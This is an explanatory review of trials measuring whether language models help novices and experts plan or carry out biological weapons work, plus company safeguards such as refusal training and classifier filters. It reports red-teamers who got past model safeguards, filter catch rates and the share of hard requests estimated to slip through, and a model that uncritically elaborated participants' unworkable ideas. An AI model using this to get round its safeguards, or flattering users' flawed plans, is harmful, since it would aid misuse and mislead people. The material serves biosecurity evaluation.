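The teams' backgrounds made more difference than access to a model. Two extra teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both had a model, but their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of the 15. A third extra team, skilled at getting past models' safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. Its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of academic papers. Its overall score is also less reliable, because only four experts judged the plan, and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

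Refusals probably hid some of what the models could do. One of the two models declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but the teams had to check what it told them. One team using it reported getting the information it needed, yet wrote the worst plan of the 12 regular teams. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much a model has helped them.

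Mouton and colleagues also suggest that biological attacks may be hard to plan well. A database covering 50 years of terrorism lists 209,706 attacks. Only 36 of them used biological weapons, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero.

### Experts and students with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month, reports a larger trial. The participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, completed five written research tasks. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing which participants had used the model.

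On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness, which measured how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant. The model did not save time or make the tasks feel easier.

Each half-group had only 25 people. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect, and will often miss smaller ones. On nearly every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

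OpenAI treated the result as a possible mild uplift and questioned whether statistical significance is the right test. Requiring significance helps researchers avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous has at least as much reason to worry about missing a real effect. Part of the gain in completeness may reflect only how much people wrote, because models write long, detailed answers and people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find.

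The experts' larger gain is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave only them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

OpenAI also noticed that participants found detailed technical papers more easily than it had expected. A model can help less when people can already do well with a search engine.

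### Trained biologists with Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has continued to run trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial at six other companies, so the institute evidently did not count OpenAI's work with GPT-4. The gains in Anthropic's trials, which *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes as notable, contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

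Anthropic reported two more trials in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published account of a new model's abilities and risks. The participants in both trials were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence, and they had up to 16 hours.

In one trial, biologists wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme that included 18 critical points, where any mistake would have guaranteed failure. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks and the six with only the internet averaged 37%, a statistically significant difference.

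Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, and the best contained two. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that someone was 64% of the way to success or had a 64% chance of it. An average of 4.3 mistakes means getting 76% of the 18 critical points right. If the points were independent, a person with that success rate would get all of them right less than 1% of the time. At 90%, roughly the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, the chance would be about 15%, and at 96%, about half.

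Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why average scores can rise for several generations of models while anyone's chance of success changes little, and why that chance could then rise quickly.

Small groups also make it hard to track progress from one model to the next. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model was probably not worse, since each group had only ten people and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

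In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed, and even the best plans had technical gaps. They also noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it at length without questioning it. Anthropic concluded that the model helps people elaborate on published work but can't yet tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

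Conclusions of this kind depend on the judgement of a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. But it objects that some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its claims about chemical and biological risks.

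### Novices and eight sets of tasks

The most detailed study of beginners on written tests is by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, published in February 2026. It is the source of the 4.16 ratio cited earlier. The study used eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through six of the sets over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and some programming experience but little experience of complex biology experiments, did the other two sets, which involved coding and longer projects. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, while the longest project allowed 13 hours.

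The ten people who answered questions alternated between using the internet alone and using it with a choice of models, so each served as their own control. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47 participants to work with or without models.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the paper's summary uses it to mean 4.16 times "more accurate". Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27% if accuracy without them is 5%.

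This improvement is large and statistically solid, but the assisted novices still got more than four in five tasks wrong by this overall measure. Scores varied widely between task sets. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without them.

Only the 13-hour project showed no benefit: participants scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that project, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, finding the relevant knowledge. That explanation would fit the result of RAND's highest-scoring team, which did well by reading the literature. The 13-hour project's result is somewhat uncertain because the instructions left out a required part of the task.

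Four of the task sets had scores from experts who had worked without models, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Experts with equal time might have done better, so the comparison is weaker evidence of expert-level ability than the scores alone suggest.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This exception is doubtful because some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online. The researchers therefore stopped collecting data for that test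 early.

Zhang and colleagues think that many novices got less from the models than they could have. Most novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a test where the model usually does better than the user, but a user who simply defers won't catch the model's mistakes.

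According to the paper, 89.6% of those with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is worrying, but weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards would provide. The researchers partly used language models to classify people's written comments, and the same analysis recorded model refusals in 22% of cases where people had no model to use, compared with 25% where they had one. Many people may also have seen no refusals because their technical questions had legitimate uses.

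### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight task sets, comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has become a standard benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Each question describes a problem in complex laboratory work, sometimes with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong. Virologists normally learn this troubleshooting through practice, so the benchmark was an attempt to measure practical knowledge with a written test.

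On this test, people and models have to select all the correct statements in a list and none of the incorrect ones, whereas a typical multiple-choice question asks for one right answer. With five statements there are 32 combinations, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. Even experts get most of the questions wrong.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
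| Experts without a model | 22.2% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |

The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the other two from Anthropic. The novices with only the internet did little better than guessing. In the test's original 2025 paper, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Mythos Preview has since scored more than twice the expert average.

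These results show that models know more than textbook biology. But Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on this test, and the protocols biologists wrote with its help still had an average of 4.3 critical mistakes. Each test question describes one problem, already stated clearly by someone who understands it, while a person planning a whole project has to get many connected decisions right and notice problems that nobody has pointed out.

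### What a written score measures

A test like this measures what a person can submit with a model's help, which may differ from what the person understands. Because the models alone often outscored assisted novices, someone who understood nothing and copied the model's answer would often have done better than someone who tried to reason with it. Understanding matters more in practice, where nobody checks the answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, assisted novices who said they were completely confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models.

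Written tests also do not measure practical skill. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out. A laboratory trial used models from the same period as those used by Zhang and colleagues. Novices with access to the models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without access.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that determined people can sometimes learn difficult practical work outside a professional laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how often they succeed, or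 of whether they could do the same in biology, where living material brings different problems.

A one-off test can also underestimate a model that helps someone over a long period. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of its models, argues that a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a website, could respond when someone runs into trouble with an unfamiliar process. It could also supply some of the knowledge that people usually pick up from experienced colleagues. Participants who spend two days on a plan never try it out, so they can't return to the model with the results. A real attacker could do so for months, although each failed attempt would cost money and increase the risk of discovery.

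A plan with several fatal mistakes would fail unless its author found and corrected them, but even a plan without any could fail in the laboratory. Low scores are therefore more reassuring than high scores are alarming, provided the test gave people a capable model, enough time and no refusals. RAND's study didn't meet those conditions, and OpenAI's met them only in part, because the students may have faced refusals and the models could not browse the internet. Anthropic's recent trials come closer. OpenAI describes its test as a possible "tripwire" that could show when more testing is needed, which is a more realistic use for a written score than estimating the chance of an attack.

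### Experts or novices?

Researchers disagree about whether models add more danger by helping novices or by helping people who already have training. Part of the disagreement comes from whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models raised novices' average score more than fivefold, a gain of about 23 percentage points. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the biologists' score rose by a factor of 1.7, which was a gain of 27 points. The tasks were too different to show which group gained more.

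None of these studies gave experts and novices the same model and the same tasks. OpenAI came closest, but its two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no models, so the study shows that novices with models can outperform experts without them on some tests, but not how much models would have helped the experts.

Those who worry most about novices stress how many of them there are. The need for specialised knowledge has historically kept most people from trying to make biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models are removing part of that barrier. The experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic tended to think that the model helped most where its user knew least. One of them warned that this impression might be misleading, because people find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

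That warning is a good reason to doubt that novices are the most immediate danger. RAND's least experienced teams did badly even with a model. Gupta and colleagues found little confirmed benefit for beginners in a much larger exercise, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants in the biological scenarios had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned with a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others planned with a search engine and then revised their plans with a model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

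The experts sometimes rated the models' instructions as highly as teaching by someone with a PhD. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans, meaning one both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological scenarios. The model may still have helped with biology, but the results show that a beginner can have good instructions without producing a good plan.

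Gupta and colleagues also explain why the earlier studies are hard to combine. Researchers have defined "non-expert" differently, covered different parts of an attack, and used different scoring systems and standards for what counts as uplift. A participant in OpenAI's student group might have been too experienced to count as a beginner in Amazon's study.

Top specialists may have the least to learn from a model. Anthropic found that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and most of those who tested Mythos Preview thought its main value was saving time. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and nobody gave it a 4. Saving time still matters to a group with many tasks and few skilled people. In a 2026 assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.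 It was also much less sure that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons than it had been about earlier models.

The most worrying group may therefore be people between novices and top experts, such as biologists with ordinary laboratory training but no experience of the particular work involved. They have some of the practical skills that a model can't put in writing, and they are better able than novices to notice its mistakes. Unlike top experts, they lack specialised knowledge that a model can supply. There are far fewer of them than novices, and very few people of any background want to cause a pandemic. But Anthropic's protocol trial recruited such people, and their scores rose substantially. Hands-on trials have mostly recruited novices, so there is little evidence of how much of that gain would carry over to the laboratory.

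## The eight-week laboratory trial with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* showed that language models greatly improved novices' scores on written biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help novices do physical laboratory work, in the largest randomised trial of this question published so far.

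In the summer of 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The safety filters were off, so refusals probably hid less of the models' ability than in RAND's study.

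Participants attempted five basic laboratory tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, together stood in for producing a virus. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a whole project. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked but could not ask another person for technical help. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

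About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They were beginners in the laboratory, but many knew more biology than the average person.

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Core: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) | 69% | 55% |
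| Core: a task with DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: the final production task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: a measurement task | 10% | 7% |

The preregistered main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the models, and found no significant benefit (P = 0.759).

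### Nine completions

The researchers had expected many more people to complete the core tasks. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would do so. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

The low completion rate made smaller effects hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, was 73%. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would have required well over 300 people in each group. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

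The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The models could therefore have doubled the completion rate without the trial showing it, but the interval excludes the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for.

It also excludes the effect that outside forecasters had predicted. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong record in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while the experienced forecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The differences between the three groups of forecasters are uncertain because each group was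 small, but all three expected the models to help more than they did.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The size of this revision seems sensible, since the trial is evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models but provides much less evidence about a moderate one.

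### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues analyzed the results of all five tasks together. Their statistical model estimated each task's difficulty, each participant's ability, and how much access to language models changed the chance of success. Because almost everyone contributed several results, the combined analysis gave the researchers far more information than the nine completions did.

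People with language models would be an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. By the same analysis, the chance that the language models helped at all was 85.5%.

For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with models finished, because the analysis also uses their better results in most of the individual tasks. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, so a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two more successes per hundred people, and a ratio of 2.35 about nine more.

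These estimates deserve less weight than the preregistered result, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. They reduced the risk of choosing a favourable method by using the version that best predicted results left out of the calculation. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates. The figure of 1.4 is still better treated as a prediction to test in the next trial than as a measured benefit.

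Cell culture was the single task with the best evidence that models helped. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. The researchers also tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

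People with models also generally got further through the tasks. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A more suitable analysis gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

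Faster progress could matter to someone with more than eight weeks. But a person who reaches a late step sooner may still get stuck there, and the trial ended too early to show how many participants would have finished.

### What the participants found useful

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some laboratory skills, such as avoiding contamination or recognising healthy cells, better than text does.

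Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the model users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to difficult work.

Some participants may have used the models badly. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, and those in the model group sent an average of 23 requests a day. But 40% of that group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and heavy users may have been people who were already struggling.

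In a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's researchers, warns that such trials may underestimate how much a model can help a more skilled user. The trials' results depend on both the model's ability and the participant's ability to draw on it. A model may also become more useful over several months as other people build tools around it.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and defined success in advance. But participants could not study between sessions, and a real attacker could spend far more than 156 hours. It is hard to know which of these differences matters most, so the completion rate is a poor estimate of anyone's chance of making a real weapon.

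### Wrong advice before the practical work

The DNA task was the only one on which the model group did worse than the internet group. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and SecureBio, used participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to explain this result. They examined a choice that participants had to make on a computer before the practical work. If participants chose wrongly, the laboratory work would fail however well they did it.

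Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for this task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, and 12 of the 77 completed the task. From these figures, 44 people appeared to have requested the right materials and then failed in the laboratory, which would be strong evidence that practical skill was the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had picked the wrong materials. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who had reached the hands-on stage with a choice that could work. The 12 successes are 21% of the 56, but 41% of those 29.

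The models caused at least some of these failures, since they often gave wrong advice in the chats. They should have been especially useful at this step because it required no physical skill. Hong and colleagues had also found that people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

The 41% probably overestimates how many novices could manage the practical work, because people who made a workable choice may have been more capable in general than those who didn't. If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the model group, twice the actual figure and well above the internet group's 18%.

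Better advice on this choice would have had a limited effect on the trial's main result. Only 18% of the model group completed the final core task, so at most 18% could have completed all three, even if everyone had succeeded at the DNA task. Mistakes in the DNA task don't explain the failures in the final one, because the researchers supplied the DNA it required.

### A pilot with ten people

An earlier, smaller trial had produced results slightly more favourable to the models. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, with no wet-lab experience. All ten attempted a common, harmless procedure lasting about three days, five using only the internet and five using both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

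On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which did not have it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in four. The paper reports that four of the five people with the model and three of the five in the internet group had succeeded after two attempts. However, it describes only one extra success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two.

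Experts helped novices who got stuck, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, too small to give statistically significant results. Their observations of how people used the models are more informative. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that accepted speech and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

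Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. But if almost nobody completes the procedure with AI either, as happened in the larger trial, researchers can't tell a moderate benefit from none. The task has to be hard for the internet group but possible for some people with a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into stages and letting people who fail one stage go on to the next.

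### How much protection tacit knowledge provides

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people thought the eight-week trial confirmed that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier to complex biological work, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that learning simple manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object to treating all of these abilities as one obstacle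 because they think the simplest routes to causing harm need only basic skills.

They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of high-school students take part in a biological engineering competition each year. Many people can therefore learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers and colleagues to correct their mistakes, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

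The trial gives more direct support to the claim about basic skills. Within eight weeks, 55% of the internet group taught themselves cell culture without a model or a teacher, although the technique supposedly depends on practised manual skill and visual judgement. The reanalysis also weakens the case for tacit knowledge, because 31 of the 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task made a wrong choice unrelated to manual skill.

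Even so, 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice failed to complete that task. In the internet group, only five of 76 people completed all three core tasks, although they had a prepared laboratory and unlimited attempts. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise argue that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people. Some participants may have failed because they lacked time or planned badly, so these figures don't measure practical skill alone. But they make it unlikely that improved written advice would have been enough for most participants.

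The evidence suggests that many novices can learn individual techniques quickly, so inexperience alone is weak protection against a patient person. Combining several techniques is much harder, and the trial didn't require participants to join the tasks into one project. The main remaining dispute is over how much expert judgement a dangerous project would need, which a trial with harmless tasks and supplied materials can't settle.

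Models could also weaken some parts of the barrier more than others. Jia and colleagues note that some expert judgement counts as tacit only because people rarely write it down or it is hard to find. A model could plausibly supply that knowledge. It can't give anyone muscle memory, though it might help them notice sooner that they are practising the wrong thing.

### Would newer models help more?

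There appears to be no published hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that these models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models also handled poorly written requests much worse than the newer ones, which matters because novices often don't know what information to give. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift, but they come from studying the models' answers rather than watching people use those answers in a laboratory.

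Other findings about language models have quickly gone out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had become significantly weaker. Many of the expired claims were about mistakes that newer models no longer make. Newer models may likewise give better advice than participants got in the eight-week trial, but the manual work will be just as difficult.

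Models also still struggle with practical laboratory decisions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scientists routinely adapt procedures in this way, so a novice who relied on one of these models would still get a good deal of incomplete or wrong advice.

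Models did even worse at deciding which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records a real laboratory had when it faced a decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. Novices, unlike experts, usually couldn't give such hints.

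The scores may be low partly because Reilly and colleagues compared each answer with what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. The test also has only 20 tasks, so small differences between agents are unreliable. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a larger test, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Such tests can show whether a model gives good advice, but not whether a beginner can follow it.

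The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow improvement. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be very unlikely to detect an improvement that small. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a faster rise.

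Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If the internet group's completion rate stayed at 6.6%, a repeat of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. He argues for new trials about every six months, because companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks a shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

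Righetti also says that trials should start testing whether models help teams of experts with new designs, although such studies would be much harder to run safely. He argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed, because effective ones can take months to develop.

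## The safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI adopted as a precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, before any published trial had shown that their models gave novices dangerous help in a laboratory. Each company was following a written policy with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

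A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches OpenAI's threshold, called "High" capability, if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither definition specifies how much help counts as significant or meaningful. Because this help is also hard to measure, a company can easily reach a model's release date without knowing whether the model has reached the threshold.

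Anthropic says its policy requires the stronger standard when a model crosses the threshold, and also when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

### Two decisions made in doubt

Anthropic first applied the stronger standard, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the standard. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous Claude model on test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating the model and said it might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. It had started preparing them earlier, partly to find their faults before it needed them.

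In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic called the possibility that AI could help individuals make such weapons "not yet empirically established" and thought nobody could put a well-founded number on the risk.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

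Its test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions about failed experiments, the model did no better than earlier ones, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it was the best model tested but scored below the median expert (42%). It improved most clearly on questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, answering four of ten hard questions of this kind, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

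Seven experts also tried a version without safeguards. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields a great deal, but that undergraduates would still lack practical skill and judgement. This fits the evidence from written tests that people with ordinary laboratory training may be the most worrying group. But the experts found mistakes that could have wasted months of a fairly experienced person's work.

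OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements together could move a model past it. Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, which is more than OpenAI had claimed.

The argument for acting early is that a company can loosen a filter that frustrates biologists unnecessarily, but nobody can undo a successful attack. This argument needs a limit, because no test can prove that a model is harmless, so it could justify strict safeguards on every chatbot. In practice, both companies waited for some sign of danger. Anthropic did not apply the stronger standard to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, because its test results had improved only modestly.

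Before these decisions, the companies could argue that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Once they stopped relying on that argument, their case for releasing a model depended on how well its safeguards worked.

### Refusals, filters, monitoring and vetted access

Both companies expect an attacker to need a model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so they focus on preventing sustained help. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It measures the added harm against what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023. This fixed baseline captures the total increase in danger, which is easy to miss if each new model is compared only with the one before.

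Anthropic's expectation of a long project could be wrong. The company acknowledges that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and it has only provisionally left this case out of its main analysis. The eight-week laboratory trial gives some support to Anthropic's expectation, since even novices who succeeded at cell culture typically needed several attempts and would have had reasons to return for advice.

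The first layer of protection is the model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse any help with weapons, and to give only general answers about research that could serve either medicine or an attack. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the difficult requests that biologists wrote to get dangerous answers, and to 96.9% of a set resembling the riskiest requests from ordinary users. Training can fail when a request looks unlike anything the model learned to refuse.

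Filters are separate programs that check the conversation. In OpenAI's system, a fast filter first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower model classifies the biological information and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, material from outside tools and the final answer, since an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are language models. The company wrote rules describing prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters on them.

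In tests, OpenAI's fast filter caught 96% of biology-related text. The slower one caught 83.8% of dangerous text in a deliberately hard set, which included cases an earlier version had got wrong. If all the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hardest requests would get past both the training and the filters. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different test sets and a request that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the next. Filters can also miss a danger spread over many questions, each harmless by itself.

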